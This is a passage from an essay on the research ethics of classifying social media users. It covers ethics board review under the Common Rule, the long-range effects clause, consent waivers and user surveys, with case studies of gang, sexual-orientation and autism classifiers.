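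The team looked for racial bias by assigning a race and gender to each account holder based on names, pictures and posts. Of 180 people flagged by the narcotics and terrorism searches, it coded 78.9% as white, compared with 71.8% of 788 people in a sample of Twitter users who had tagged their location in Corvallis. The difference was not statistically significant. The team coded about 7% of the flagged users as Black, while the 2010 census put the town's Black population at 1.1%. However, a coder's judgement may not match how people identify themselves, and some of the users may only have been visiting. According to the logs, Corvallis officers had never opened the results of the automated searches, so these flags probably did little harm there.

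The audit itself labeled people without asking them. The researchers' colleagues disagreed, largely along disciplinary lines, about whether it was human subjects research, and the board spent a full meeting on that question. Although the tweets were public when the program collected them, Borradaile and Burkhardt point out that few users would expect a company to collect their posts and pass them to the police, and a researcher then to obtain them through a public records request. The fact that someone appears in a police surveillance log is also more sensitive than the tweet that put them there.

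The board decided the study was human subjects research with minimal risk. It waived consent on condition that the team applied the strictest data protection, and it refused to let the team study the searches officers had typed in themselves. The researchers had to keep the data on encrypted drives and could not share individual tweets. The police had not needed such approval to monitor the same people, because the Common Rule does not treat police work as research.

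### Two lighter rulings

Emory University's board was more permissive with a study of drug use. Sarker, Al-Garadi and colleagues (2022), in *Signals of increasing co-use of stimulants and opioids from online drug forum*, sampled 13,812 people who had posted in 14 Reddit forums about opioids and collected their public posts from across the site. The team assumed that people who mentioned a drug had used it, and so counted 6,174 of them as having used both opioids and stimulants. The board exempted the study as secondary research and found that using public data did no additional harm.

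The team published only aggregate results, which supports the board's view, but its dataset linked individual accounts to a presumed history of drug use. Sarker and colleagues also note that writing to the users for consent might count as an intervention and require a higher level of approval than studying them without their knowledge.

For *Reading In-Between the Lines*, Rye, Blackburn and Beverly (2020) collected 1.68 million comments from about 101,000 users of Dissenter, which lets users comment on any web page, outside the page owner's control. Their ethics board, which they do not name, found that the data came from public posts with "no reasonable expectation of privacy".

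That describes the comments well, but the researchers also gathered user settings, such as language and viewing preferences, that were hidden in the code of the pages. They then used the toxicity of people's comments and the links between users to isolate a "hateful core" of 42 users, and found Twitter accounts under the same usernames, some active and some suspended. Carnegie Mellon's board might have had questions about this matching, since it joins two public sources to learn more about particular people. Rye and colleagues argue that the danger hateful communities pose to society outweighs the potential harm of such a study.

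### How board members disagree

These rulings concern different studies, so the boards may disagree less than they seem to. Zimmer and Chapman (2020), in *Ethical Review Boards and Pervasive Data Research*, gave American board members the same hypothetical studies and asked whether their boards would classify each as "not human subjects research", "exempt", "expedited" or "full board". In an expedited review, the chair or one or more experienced members can approve a study but cannot reject it. There were 77 usable responses, and 40 to 46 people answered each scenario.

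| Hypothetical study | Not human subjects research | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict risky drug use from public tweets, without collecting identities | 40% | 33% | 20% | 7% |
| Predict mental health from an open health forum combined with tweets, possibly with identities | 27% | 20% | 17% | 37% |
| Predict sexual preference or behaviour from dating-site photographs, using a fake profile to get them | 7% | 4% | 22% | 67% |
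| Predict students' mental health from their records and public posts, with consent | 0% | 0% | 43% | 57% |

The health forum study divided respondents most evenly. Nearly half thought it would be exempt or outside the rule altogether, while more than a third expected it to go to the full board. Nobody thought the student study would be exempt or outside the rule, even though its researchers would ask for consent. That study uses university health records and involves contact with the students, both of which clearly bring it under the rule. How a study obtains its data therefore seems to matter more to boards than whether it predicts something intimate.

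The respondents only predicted what their boards would decide, and people who volunteer for such a survey may not be typical. But their disagreement is unsurprising given how little help they had. About 70% said their institution offered no training on the ethics of such data, and 54 of 59 had no checklist or guidelines for it. Only a quarter agreed that their board's members were well versed in the technical side.

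Vitak and colleagues had found similar doubts in a 2017 survey of staff at 59 American ethics boards. Evans, quoting Zimmer, reports that 93% thought online data raised ethical issues, but only 55% considered their board well versed in the technical aspects of collecting it. Proferes and Walker note that Vitak and colleagues also found "a lack of consensus" among staff about what boards should review.

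### How often studies are reviewed

Most published studies of social media posts do not report any ethics review. In *Methods for Social Media Monitoring Related to Vaccination*, Karafillakis, Martin and colleagues (2021) examined 86 studies and found that 13 had approval from an ethics board and that boards had exempted another 9 because they used only public data. The literature search dates from December 2018, so practice may have changed since.

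Other reviews give broadly similar figures. *Ethical and Methodological Considerations of Twitter Data for Public Health Research* found that 119 studies (32%) reported ethics review or approval and 61% did not mention it. Of those 119, 68 had received an exemption and only 2 had received full approval, while most of the rest did not specify. *Approaches to Research Ethics in Health Research on YouTube* found that 15 of the 119 studies it covered had sought ethics review.

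Board approval was also uncommon in the mental health studies that Wongkoblap and colleagues reviewed. One team did not seek it because its Instagram data contained no personally identifiable information. Another decided it did not need approval to reuse an existing dataset of Facebook users.

Papers probably understate how much ethics review takes place, because researchers do not always report it. One count found that only 4% of published Twitter papers mentioned review. When Proferes and Walker later asked people who work with public Twitter data whether they had ever been through review for it, 27 of 48 said yes. The figures are not directly comparable, because a researcher who said yes may have had only one of many projects reviewed. The survey also relied on volunteers, who may care more about ethics than their colleagues. Still, the true rate of review is probably well above 4%.

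### Britain and Canada

The University of Warwick leaves less to interpretation. Its *Ethical approval for research using social media data* requires review for any research that involves people or their data, including data from social media users. Whether the posts are public mainly affects what researchers must do about consent and anonymity. A Warwick researcher who wanted to train a gang classifier on public tweets would first have to go to a committee, where they could argue that the tweets were public.

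Ethics review does not guarantee consistent answers, however. Sellers and colleagues write that British guidelines favour case-by-case decisions and that committees have no firm rules or consensus to rely on.

According to the ethics statement in *Re-evaluation of solutions to the problem of unprofessionalism in peer review*, the 2014 edition of Canada's national policy on research with people exempts research from ethics review if it relies exclusively on public information and that information is either legally accessible and appropriately protected by law, or carries no reasonable expectation of privacy. In practice, researchers may decide for themselves that posts are public and never tell an ethics committee about the study.

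*Digital ethnography*, an article on research into the QAnon conspiracy movement, traces Canadian practice partly to guidelines by Kitchin. Kitchin held that "non-intrusive" research with publicly accessible online material does not involve human subjects. The YouTube review mentions a Canadian board that nevertheless required researchers to anonymise material they took from the site.

### The case for light review

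The best argument for lighter ethics review of research on public data is that the review process was designed for more dangerous research. *Social Data*, a survey of the problems of research with such data, points out that a clinical trial can injure people severely and irreversibly. Social data research more often risks breaching privacy or exposing people to disturbing images, so a process designed for it could be more suitable than one built for medicine. Sarker and colleagues give another reason to use public data, arguing that ignoring it during the opioid epidemic could mean missing ways to prevent overdoses.

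Coffin, who works for a commercial ethics board, argues in *Ethical Considerations for the Use of Social Media in the Human Subjects* (2025) that researchers should treat posts as private even when anyone can read them, because people expect what they write on a profile to stay in that setting. Coffin compares posts with medical records, which researchers can also sometimes use without consent. Laws and institutions protect those records, but social media users often have no comparable protection. Coffin would still let boards waive consent for low-risk studies if researchers protect people's identities and consider public notices or a way to opt out.

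Coffin's employer is a commercial board that earns money from review, so it has an interest in the answer, but the argument is sound for classifiers of people. The case for light review works well for a study that counts opinions about vaccines, but less well for one that marks individual accounts as belonging to gang members, which could do those people far more harm. Both studies use public posts, so a test based on whether posts are public would treat them alike. A better test, found in the Common Rule's exemption for observed behaviour, is whether disclosure could expose people to legal liability or damage their reputation or job prospects. If boards applied that test to all research on public posts, they could pass the vaccine study quickly and examine the gang study properly. The test would still protect only the users studied, and under a separate clause boards should not count the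 long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

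## What harms an ethics board may weigh

The Common Rule requires a board to weigh a study's risks against its benefits, but it limits which risks the board may count. For the gang classifier, that limit probably excludes the most serious harm, the arrest of someone the police later flag with it.

### The long-range effects clause

Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), risks to subjects must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result". A board should consider only risks and benefits that may result from the research, and should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for. The rule's only example of such an effect is the possible effect of research on public policy. The Justice Department, which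 paid for some of the gang study, has the same clause in its own version of the rule, *Criteria for IRB approval of research* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

The clause comes from the national commission that wrote the Belmont Report. In its recommendations, printed in the Federal Register (1978), the commission gave a slightly longer example, effects "on public policy affecting a segment of the population". It added that such effects might still matter to a university deciding whether to host the research, and that the board could advise on them. The US health department, HHS, left out this addition when it put the clause into its regulations. HHS (1981) reports that a few commenters on the draft found the clause unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others agreed that boards should ignore long-range effects.

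Neither the commission nor HHS explained why boards should ignore a study's possible effects on policy. They most likely wanted to prevent political vetoes. A study of welfare, race or policing may support policies that some board members oppose, and if members could count those policies as a risk, they could block the study because of what it might find. Academic freedom was certainly a concern at the time. Commenters told HHS that letting boards judge scientific methods could subvert it, and HHS dropped the requirement that boards do so, though the reason it gave was that peer review already covered methods.

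The clause also treats harms and benefits differently. A board has to ignore long-range harms, but it still weighs the importance of the knowledge, which for applied research usually lies in how people will later use it. The gang researchers could therefore present safer neighbourhoods as a reason to approve their study, but the board would have to ignore a member's objection that the police might use the same classifier to watch innocent people.

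### Whose arrest counts

If the police obtained the gang researchers' records through a leak or a subpoena and arrested a human subject who appears in them, the arrest would be a risk of the research under any interpretation. The commission warned in 1978 that in studies of illegal behaviour, documents linking people to the research put them at risk, and that the safest protection is to keep no written record of who they are. The same reasoning applies to the Los Angeles and Chicago users whom the researchers flagged during the study, since a leaked list of flagged accounts would come directly from the research.

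If the police run the finished classifier on a whole city and arrest the same person because it flags them, the arrest results from applying what the study produced. A board could therefore dismiss it as a long-range effect, even though the person was a subject. If the classifier flags a neighbour who was never in the study, the board has a second reason to dismiss the harm, because the rule asks boards to weigh risks to subjects.

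On the narrow reading, both of these arrests are outside the board's responsibility, because the study would be over before the police used the classifier. HHS supported this reading in 1981 when it advised boards to consider only what may result from "the conduct of the research".

The broad reading relies on the regulation's wording, which refers to risks that may result from "the research" and does not mention its conduct. An arrest a month after researchers release a classifier is hardly a long-range effect. A classifier is also more than knowledge, because a police force can run it directly, whereas a finding about gangs affects people only after someone has turned it into a policy. Even on this reading, a board would need some other basis to consider people who were never subjects, such as the Belmont Report's remark that research can put society at large at risk.

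The narrow reading fits the history better. The commission's reference to "a segment of the population" suggests that it knew research could harm groups outside the study and excluded those harms anyway. However, it was writing about knowledge that would reach those groups through public policy, which people can at least debate and oppose, whereas the police can start using a classifier without any public debate.

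### The advisory committee's four tests

In March 2022 SACHRP, the health secretary's advisory committee on research with people, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards identify risks to "non-subjects" and try to reduce them. Non-subjects are living people who are exposed to research risks, or likely to be, but do not meet the definition of a human subject. They include the family of someone in a vaccine trial, who might catch the disease, and people who share a trait that a study's results stigmatise.

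SACHRP argues that the regulations do not forbid boards to consider such people and that many boards already do. It also cites as a precedent the reparations that the US government began paying in 1975 to 22 wives, 17 children and 2 grandchildren who had probably contracted syphilis from men in the Tuskegee study.

To keep the task manageable, SACHRP suggests judging each risk in four ways:

- Probability: how likely is the harm?
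- Magnitude: how severe or extensive would it be?
- Foreseeability: could the board reasonably predict it?
- Causal proximity: does it follow directly from the research, or only through a chain of later events?

SACHRP would also have boards consider only risks to non-subjects that are greater than minimal, meaning greater than the ordinary risks of daily life.

The possible harms of a classifier built for the police largely meet the first three tests. Nobody can say in advance whether a particular police force will adopt it, but if one does, it will almost certainly flag some people wrongly, and the wrong flags could easily outnumber the correct ones. Surveillance or arrest is a serious harm, well above minimal risk. It is also foreseeable, because the gang researchers named police surveillance as a purpose of their work.

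The classifier would probably fail the fourth test. SACHRP accepts the long-range effects clause and regards a harm as remote if it depends on a chain of events, even if the harm is foreseeable. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of adolescents with a juvenile record. The study could stigmatise these families, which SACHRP considers a direct effect that a board should try to reduce. The results might also lead to policies that put such families under more surveillance, but SACHRP calls this "speculative, contingent, and outside the IRB's consideration".

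A board that wanted to consider arrests could reply that the two cases differ. The aggression study would lead to surveillance only if officials based a new policy on it, whereas the gang classifier's purpose is surveillance. SACHRP's own examples offer some support for considering arrests. For a study of whether credit scores predict how well doctors perform in surgical training, SACHRP lists discrimination against low-income applicants as a possible harm. That harm would occur only if hospitals started using credit scores, so it is about as indirect as an arrest that results from a published classifier.

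A board that nevertheless followed the aggression example could consider the stigma caused by a paper that presents certain slang, emoji and music as signs of gang membership, but not the arrests that the classifier makes possible. SACHRP particularly wants boards to protect people who are "unknowingly exposed to risk" and cannot protect themselves. People classified later fit this description well, but the fourth test would exclude most of the harms they could face.

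The recommendations are also only advice to the health secretary. Boards do not have to follow them, and can apply them only to studies they review. SACHRP acknowledges that research on data that identifies nobody can go unreviewed, although its published conclusions may harm a group or community. It leaves sponsors, institutions, researchers and journal editors to deal with such harm. A team that uses only anonymous data to protect the users it studies could therefore bypass the only review in which a board might have asked about people classified later.

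### Predicting sexual orientation from photographs

A Stanford University study shows that an ethics board's approval may cover little. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating site. They labelled users as gay or straight by the gender of the partners the users were looking for. They used an existing face-recognition program to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then used logistic regression to find which combinations of numbers went with each label.

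Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the classifier identified the gay man 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. With five photographs of each person, the classifier was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women.

The Economist's *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality* explains that the 91% accuracy figure applies only to pairs in which one man is known to be gay, and that accuracy would be much lower outside the laboratory. Wang and Kosinski ran a more realistic test with 1,000 men, about 7% of them gay. Of the 100 men the classifier ranked as most likely to be gay, 47 were. More than half of those labels were wrong, but the list still contained almost seven times as many gay men as a random one would, which a government that persecutes gay men might consider good enough.

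Stanford's ethics board approved the study and later allowed the researchers to publish anonymised data. Its approval concerned the dating site's users, but the greater danger is to people on whom somebody might later use such a classifier. A Stanford board was unlikely to treat queer people in sub-Saharan Africa, for example, as subjects. OpenGlobalRights' *“AI gaydar” and the consequences for Queer privacy in Africa* describes countries in the region where they often cannot meet safely in person. They depend on the internet, where they have developed their own vocabulary and signals, which such software could undermine.

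News of the study spread in September 2017, before publication. An official of the Human Rights Campaign, an American gay rights organisation, called it "junk science" and urged Stanford to distance itself from the study. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which had already accepted the paper, re-examined its ethics and then published it in early 2018.

*The study has been approved by the IRB* (2017) takes its title from a common defence of such work. In it, PERVADE, a team that studies the ethics of research with large-scale data, argued that people mistake a board's approval for ethical clearance, when approval means only that a study meets the rules for protecting its subjects. The argument holds even if the full board examines a study thoroughly, because the full board must also follow the long-range effects clause, which tells it not to count the possible long-range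 effects of applying the findings as risks of the research.

Wang and Kosinski defended their paper as a warning. In the abstract, reprinted in Bownds's *Computerized Gaydar* (2018), they note that companies and governments increasingly use computer vision to detect intimate traits, and conclude that the findings "expose a threat to the privacy and safety of gay men and women". They had also built the classifier from widely available tools, so anyone could have made one without their help.

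The value of the warning depends partly on what the classifier detected. Wang and Kosinski thought it was mainly facial structure. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell disagreed in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018). They pointed out that the study's composite faces differed in more superficial ways. The average straight woman, for example, seemed to be wearing eyeshadow. If the classifier relied on makeup and grooming, it might do much worse on passport photographs or security footage, and people could avoid detection by changing how they look. The warning would then be exaggerated, though a government that believed in the classifier could still harm people.

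In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang reply that two other teams have replicated the study with independently collected data. This is good evidence that such photographs contain information about sexual orientation, but replication alone does not show whether that information is in the shape of a face or in the makeup.

It was also hard to settle the matter with the released data. The researchers had told users to expect "minimally different" results, but *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, by the statistician Andrew Gelman, discusses results that differed from the published ones by more than that. The researchers had added random noise and reordered the measurements of each face, though Gelman did not claim to know the full explanation for the difference. They had also written that nobody should use the data for new research, which Gelman found strange. Such measures can protect the people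 in the photographs, but they make it harder to check a claim that matters to everybody the classifier might be used on.

The warning defence also shows why the clause is lopsided. A board that counts a better-informed public as part of the importance of the knowledge is counting a long-range effect of the study, so it would be fairer to also count the risk that the paper encourages someone to build the tool for actual use.

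### The mission-creep objection

Many researchers would rather have boards do less. SACHRP describes the complaint that boards have become responsible "for all things ethical", known as mission creep, which takes time away from protecting subjects. The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* that American regulators applied a safeguard from medicine to the social sciences without defining the problem it was supposed to solve there. Schrag told IRB Advisor in *The Big Chill* that he hoped for a return to the 1980s, "when exempt meant exempt". If boards have already gone too far with interviews and surveys, asking them to predict the social effects of software would make the problem worse.

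Ethics boards may also be unable to assess a project's impact well. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers*, a 2020 paper on health data and tissue, points out that nobody can fully evaluate that impact before the results are in. Few researchers can forecast it rigorously, and a board may be reluctant to challenge a forecast from an established scientist.

SACHRP replies that these concerns justify limiting what boards consider, but not ignoring people outside the study. Its four tests are one such limit. Boards can also rely on specialists, as they already do when a radiation safety or biosafety committee examines part of a project. Others want boards to go further. *Beyond Research Ethics*, a 2019 paper on research that combines neuroscience and computing, warns that focusing on the individual participant can obscure larger ethical issues. *The Need for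 IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* (2024) recommends that boards learn to assess the social effects of portable brain scanners that use AI.

The objection about competence is strong for basic research, whose uses nobody can foresee, but weaker for a classifier whose makers have said who should use it. A board reviewing the gang study could have asked what an officer was supposed to do with a flag, without having to predict the future of policing. It could also have asked how many people the classifier would wrongly flag at a realistic base rate, which the researchers could have worked out with a few lines of arithmetic.

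Letting ethics boards reject studies because of their likely use risks political vetoes. If board members who distrust the police could reject a gang classifier for this reason, members who disapprove of homosexuality could reject a study of gay men's health on similar grounds. Boards could reduce this risk by asking researchers to estimate the harm and plan for it, without being able to reject studies because of it.

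The commission's original arrangement had the board advise on wider consequences and the university decide. Part of it survives in section 46.112 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which allows university officials to refuse research that a board has approved. Dividing the work this way keeps boards out of politics but leaves the decision to administrators, who may care more about grants and the university's reputation than about strangers a classifier might flag. A few institutions instead have separate panels review harm to society.

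## Consent from people who do not know they are studied

An ethics board can protect the people being studied by requiring researchers to get their consent first, even if it ignores what the police might do with the finished classifier. The Common Rule requires informed consent by default for research on human subjects. Researchers who classify social media accounts rarely seek it, and Fiesler and Proferes (2018) note in *“Participant” Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* that most researchers who use sets of tweets do not notify the people who wrote them either.

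### Why researchers seldom ask

Researchers who do not seek consent usually cite the scale of their studies. Sloan, Morgan and colleagues (2015), in *Who Tweets?*, searched about 398,000 profile descriptions for the ages and occupations of British Twitter users, and argue that it is "not practically possible" to seek consent for such research. The argument is convincing for hundreds of thousands of accounts, but much less so for the 400 that the Wright State researchers labelled as gang members, since they had checked each account by eye and could have messaged its owner.

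Writing to users for information makes them human subjects under the Common Rule, whereas collecting their posts without contact may not. A team that tries to act ethically by contacting users can therefore face more paperwork. Contact may also spoil the data. In *From “a Fair Game” to “a Form of Covert Research”* (Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick, 2018), a member of a British ethics committee recalls researchers who feared that people in a chatroom would stop being candid if the team announced itself.

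Even if some users reply, researchers cannot easily tell who they are. Williams, Burnap and colleagues (2017), in *Users’ View of Ethics in Social Media Research*, point out that this makes it hard to judge whether someone is able to consent, and that researchers may have to find a child's guardians. The people who agree may also differ from those who refuse or never answer. Fiesler and Proferes surveyed 100 people who mainly used protected Twitter accounts, which only approved followers can read, and found them less favourable to research than users of public accounts. A classifier trained only on willing users might work worse on wary ones, so asking for consent could lead to more errors about people classified later.

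Some people would refuse consent if asked. It is hard to imagine many gang members agreeing to let their data train a classifier meant to help the police watch gangs. Expected refusal is a different kind of problem from practical difficulties such as scale and bias, although researchers sometimes list them together. A team that goes ahead when it expects people to refuse is acting against their likely wishes, whereas a team that cannot reach people does not know what they would say.

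### When a board may waive consent

Studies that a board considers exempt, or not human subjects research at all, need no waiver. For the rest, section 46.116(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) allows a board to waive consent if five conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
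- If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research with information that identifies nobody.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give the subjects additional relevant information afterwards.

SACHRP (2008) described minimal risk, the ordinary risk of daily life, as a threshold of harm "low enough" to justify waiving consent. A leaked list of supposed gang members could get people arrested or attacked by rivals, which is well above that threshold. The label "extremist" is no safer, because publishing conclusions about identifiable people's extreme views could expose them to stigma or physical harm, as Williams and colleagues warn. But an ethics board considers the likelihood of a leak as well as its severity, and strict data protection reduces the likelihood. Oregon State's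 board took this approach when it waived consent for the audit of police monitoring in Corvallis.

SACHRP advised boards to ask whether the research itself would be impracticable if consent were required, not merely whether getting consent would be. Convenience, cost and speed should not decide the matter on their own. The gang researchers would have struggled to argue that there were too many people to ask, at least for their training accounts. They could have argued that the few people who agreed would be too unlike the rest, or that hardly anyone would agree. But if a board accepts the second argument, strong objections to a study make it easier to do the study without asking people.

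The condition on identifiable information is easier to meet, because a classifier needs the text of the tweets, and in the gang study the pictures, either of which can identify a person. It does not need names, and a team can remove handles before training. A board could reasonably grant the waiver while requiring the researchers to keep names separate from the rest of the data.

A study that most of its subjects would refuse should have trouble meeting the rule's requirement on their rights and welfare, but the rule does not specify which rights count. If a board considers only legal rights, people who posted publicly in the United States lose little. If it includes the Belmont Report's respect for persons, it is hard to see how overriding an almost certain refusal could leave their rights intact. The rule protects an actual refusal only when researchers have asked someone for "broad consent",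 a general permission to store and reuse their identifiable information. If the person said no, a board cannot waive consent for that use, but this protection does not apply when researchers never ask.

The remaining duty is to inform people afterwards. For the gang study, this would have meant telling 400 people that a university had labelled them as gang members. Some would have been alarmed, and some could have said that the label was wrong. The duty applies only "whenever appropriate", so a board can decide that it is kinder not to tell them.

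Under the rule, a board could probably waive consent for a gang or extremism classifier if it was satisfied with the data security and took a narrow view of rights. All five conditions concern the subjects or the conduct of the study, so a board can apply them without considering people classified later.

### Why accepting a platform's terms is not consent

Researchers often argue that users consented by accepting terms that let the platform share their posts. Sloan and colleagues take roughly this view of Twitter, but add that researchers should still publish only aggregate results.

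Informed consent to research requires that people know what a study is for, what it involves and what could go wrong, and that they can decline without penalty. Someone who opens a Twitter account learns none of this about a classifier that a university builds five years later, and can decline only by not using the site. Twitter's privacy policy did not mention academic research until autumn 2014. The 2017 version, which Fiesler and Proferes quote, stated that universities and other organisations analyse public information "for trends and insights". A careful reader would expect this to cover counting tweets about flu, but not classifying individual users as autistic.

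Few people read a platform's terms carefully. Williams and colleagues report interviews and focus groups with 34 people in Britain, in which participants described accepting terms unread to get to the website. In their separate survey, just under two thirds of respondents had read all or part of Twitter's terms. That share is surprisingly high and may reflect who answers surveys about ethics. They also cite a 2015 survey by Evans, Ginnis and Bartlett in which most users disagreed that accepting the terms was enough and preferred to opt in to each research project.

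The argument is weaker still for inferred labels. Users could agree to share only what they had posted, and as Williams and colleagues point out, an estimate of someone's ethnicity or sexual orientation is not something that person chose to make public. In the University of Kentucky's *The Data Debacle* (2018), Proferes contrasts Twitter with a public park, where a person who notices an observer can walk away, and calls Twitter "a one-way mirror".

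### What users think

Surveys on this question appear to contradict each other. The oldest cited here is an online pilot survey of 255 people by COSMOS, a social media research programme at Cardiff, which Sloan and colleagues report. Williams and colleagues, from the same group, later surveyed 564 people, and between 351 and 366 of them answered each question on attitudes. They recruited through social networks instead of sampling at random, and respondents' average age was 25. Fiesler and Proferes paid American crowdworkers $1.50 each in July 2016 and analysed the answers of 268 who mainly used public Twitter accounts.

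| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sloan and colleagues | Concern about university researchers using their social media information | 82% not at all or only slightly concerned |
| Williams and colleagues | Concern about university research using their Twitter posts | 84% not at all or only slightly concerned |
| Williams and colleagues | Concern about government research using them | 49% quite or very concerned |
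| Williams and colleagues | Expect to be asked before researchers publish their posts | 80% agreed |
| Williams and colleagues | Want to be anonymous in publications | 90% agreed |
| Fiesler and Proferes | Should researchers be able to use tweets without permission? | 65% said no |
| Fiesler and Proferes | Would they let a university researcher use a tweet if asked? | 53% yes, 14% no, 33% it depends |

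Williams and colleagues write in their abstract that "over four in five" expect to be asked, but the answers in their table add up to 79.7%.

Differences between the questions explain most of the contradiction. The British survey found low concern about the use of posts but high demand for consent and anonymity when posts are published. Someone may not mind a program processing their tweets but still object to a journal quoting one. People can also want to be asked without being worried, and may resent not being asked even if they would have agreed. Over half of the American respondents would have said yes to a researcher who asked.

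The reported level of concern also depends on how researchers group the answers. More than half of the 84% with little or no concern were "slightly concerned", so researchers could also report that 63% had at least some concern about university research.

The samples also differed in what they knew about how their data could be used. In the two British surveys, 73% and 76% knew that accepting the terms gave third parties access to some of their information. In the larger survey, those who knew this were less likely to expect researchers to ask permission. Among the Americans, 61% had not known that researchers use tweets, and 43% thought researchers needed permission to do so.

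None of this evidence is directly about classifiers. Fiesler and Proferes introduced their survey with examples such as studying how groups communicate or predicting the stock market, not labelling the person who wrote the tweets. Some of their more detailed questions are more relevant. Of the respondents, 27% were uncomfortable with a study using one of their tweets, and just under half with one using their entire Twitter history, which a classifier of people often needs. If the researchers also analysed profile information such as location and username, 55% were uncomfortable. Fewer respondents minded their tweets being read by a computer program (17%) than by a person (37%), but a classification study may well involve both, because people often have to label the training accounts first.

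These surveys report no question about police use. The closest is the British question about government research, which 49% of respondents found quite or very concerning, three times the share for university research. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents had roughly twice the odds of greater concern about government research. But research by a government department is very different from a police officer running a classifier on someone's account, so the 49% does not measure opposition to police use.

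### Committee members who disagree

Hibbin and colleagues interviewed 19 members of ethics committees at 13 British institutions. Most of those with little experience of social media research held one of two opposing views. Some wanted consent for every study, and one compared using posts without consent to publicising a private conversation from a staff canteen. Seven saw public posts as more or less "fair game", and thought people who did not want strangers to read something should not have posted it. One member expressed both views in the same interview.

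Members with more experience were less absolute. They called the "fair game" position naive or dangerous, but did not insist on consent when it would be impossible or would ruin the study. Instead, they wanted protections such as removing names, announcing the research in a forum, asking its moderator, or letting people withdraw later. Only four interviewees had done such research themselves, so the link between experience and opinion is tentative. Members agreed more about password-protected sites, where 17 of the 19 thought researchers needed consent.

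The experienced members' flexibility rests on the assumption that large studies do not single out individuals. One of them would not require consent for a study of 10,000 Twitter feeds because the researchers would be adding the data together and "not identifying anybody". That makes sense for a study of how often people use a hashtag, but a classifier labels each of the 10,000 accounts. A committee that approves studies because their datasets are large could let through the ones in which individuals have most at stake.

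### The #ActuallyAutistic study

In 2011 autistic activists created the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic. According to *I Am ActuallyAutistic*, an article about its rhetoric, they wanted a space of their own because non-autistic people were using the "autism" tag to promote views that demeaned autistic people. Two researchers at the University of Hawaii later used the hashtag to find training data.

Jaiswal and Washington (2024), in *Using #ActuallyAutistic on Twitter for Precision Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, hoped to make autism screening affordable for people with little access to diagnosis. They collected English tweets with that hashtag from 2014 to 2022, then selected users with words such as "autistic" or "neurodiverse" in their profile description or username. They downloaded these users' timelines, which gave them about 3.1 million tweets from 17,323 accounts, all labelled "autism".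 For comparison, they collected 1,000 other tweets a day over the same period, for a total of about 3.4 million from 171,273 accounts.

The label had no clinical basis. Some of the accounts may have belonged to parents, carers or charities, though the researchers thought this rare because people disapprove of using the hashtag without a diagnosis. Like the gang researchers, the researchers removed their search terms from the text before training.

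One classifier judged single tweets and was right 73% of the time. Another judged a user's collected tweets and had an F1 score of 0.805, but that figure combines 0.9 for the comparison group with 0.7 for the autistic group, which is the score that matters for screening. Even the 0.7 may be too high, because the average "autism" account supplied about 181 tweets and the average comparison account about 20, so the classifier could have learned something from the amount of text. The researchers also wrote that nobody should use social media to make predictions about individuals, which is hard to reconcile with screening.

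The researchers did not ask any of the roughly 188,000 users for consent. The university's ethics board approved the study through expedited review, and the university's data governance office required no further review because the data were public. The researchers encrypted user IDs and removed email addresses.

The paper appeared in February 2024. That July the journal published *Addendum* (2024) by Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues, which rewrote much of it. In the revised paper, the researchers named the lack of explicit consent as the study's main limitation and said they had deleted the dataset and models because of it. They warned that insurers could use such a model to profile people, universities to assess applicants, employers to choose whom to hire, and governments to conduct surveillance. They now claimed only to predict use of the hashtag, "an imperfect proxy for self-reported autism",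 and asked others to pause before doing more research of this kind. They cited the finding that 84% of users have little or no concern about university research, but noted that a considerable number are still concerned.

Researchers rarely criticise their own published work so openly, and the people in the dataset are probably safer for it. *Addendum* states that the researchers never shared the data with anyone. But in an earlier version of the paper, *#ActuallyAutistic Twitter dataset for precision diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder (ASD)* (2023), Jaiswal and Washington wrote that they had "released the dataset publicly", linked to it, and encouraged other researchers to use it. They described files with user IDs, profile descriptions, locations and the original text of tweets, and printed two tweets word for word. *Addendum* does not mention that version. If anyone downloaded the files,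 the researchers could not have deleted those copies.

The method also remains available after deletion, because the published paper explains how to find the accounts and train the classifier, and the 2023 version links to the code. Research of this kind has continued. *Diagnosing autism spectrum disorders using a double deep Q-Network framework*, published in August 2025, trained new classifiers on 172 tweets labelled as autistic and 158 others.

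In *Ethics of the Use of Social Media as Training Data*, a commentary that accompanied the addendum, Jaiswal and colleagues agree with PERVADE that a board's approval does not settle whether a study is ethical. They distinguish consent to use a person's data from consent to build the model at all, which they would seek from the community the model is meant to serve. The distinction is useful because a person might be happy to share their tweets and still think that nobody should build an autism detector.

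### Opt-outs, donated data and community involvement

If researchers cannot get consent in advance, they can tell people afterwards and let them withdraw. Jonathan Zong and J. Nathan Matias designed a system called Bartleby to do this. It sends the people in a study a link to a page where they can read about the research, see what data the researchers hold on them and have it removed. Many users would welcome this. In a survey by Fiesler and Proferes, 80% wanted to know if a researcher used one of their tweets, and 29% would opt out of all academic research if they could.

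Silence is weak evidence of agreement. People ignore messages from strangers, abandon accounts and mistake real notices for scams. A committee member interviewed by Hibbin and colleagues dismissed small-print opt-outs as something that "solves the conscience of the researcher but isn't consent". Fiesler and Proferes suggest that researchers could tweet at the people in a dataset and offer to remove them. That would be fine for a study of film reviews, but when the label is sensitive, as in a dataset of gang members, a public message would reveal it. A private message would be safer, if the platform allows one.

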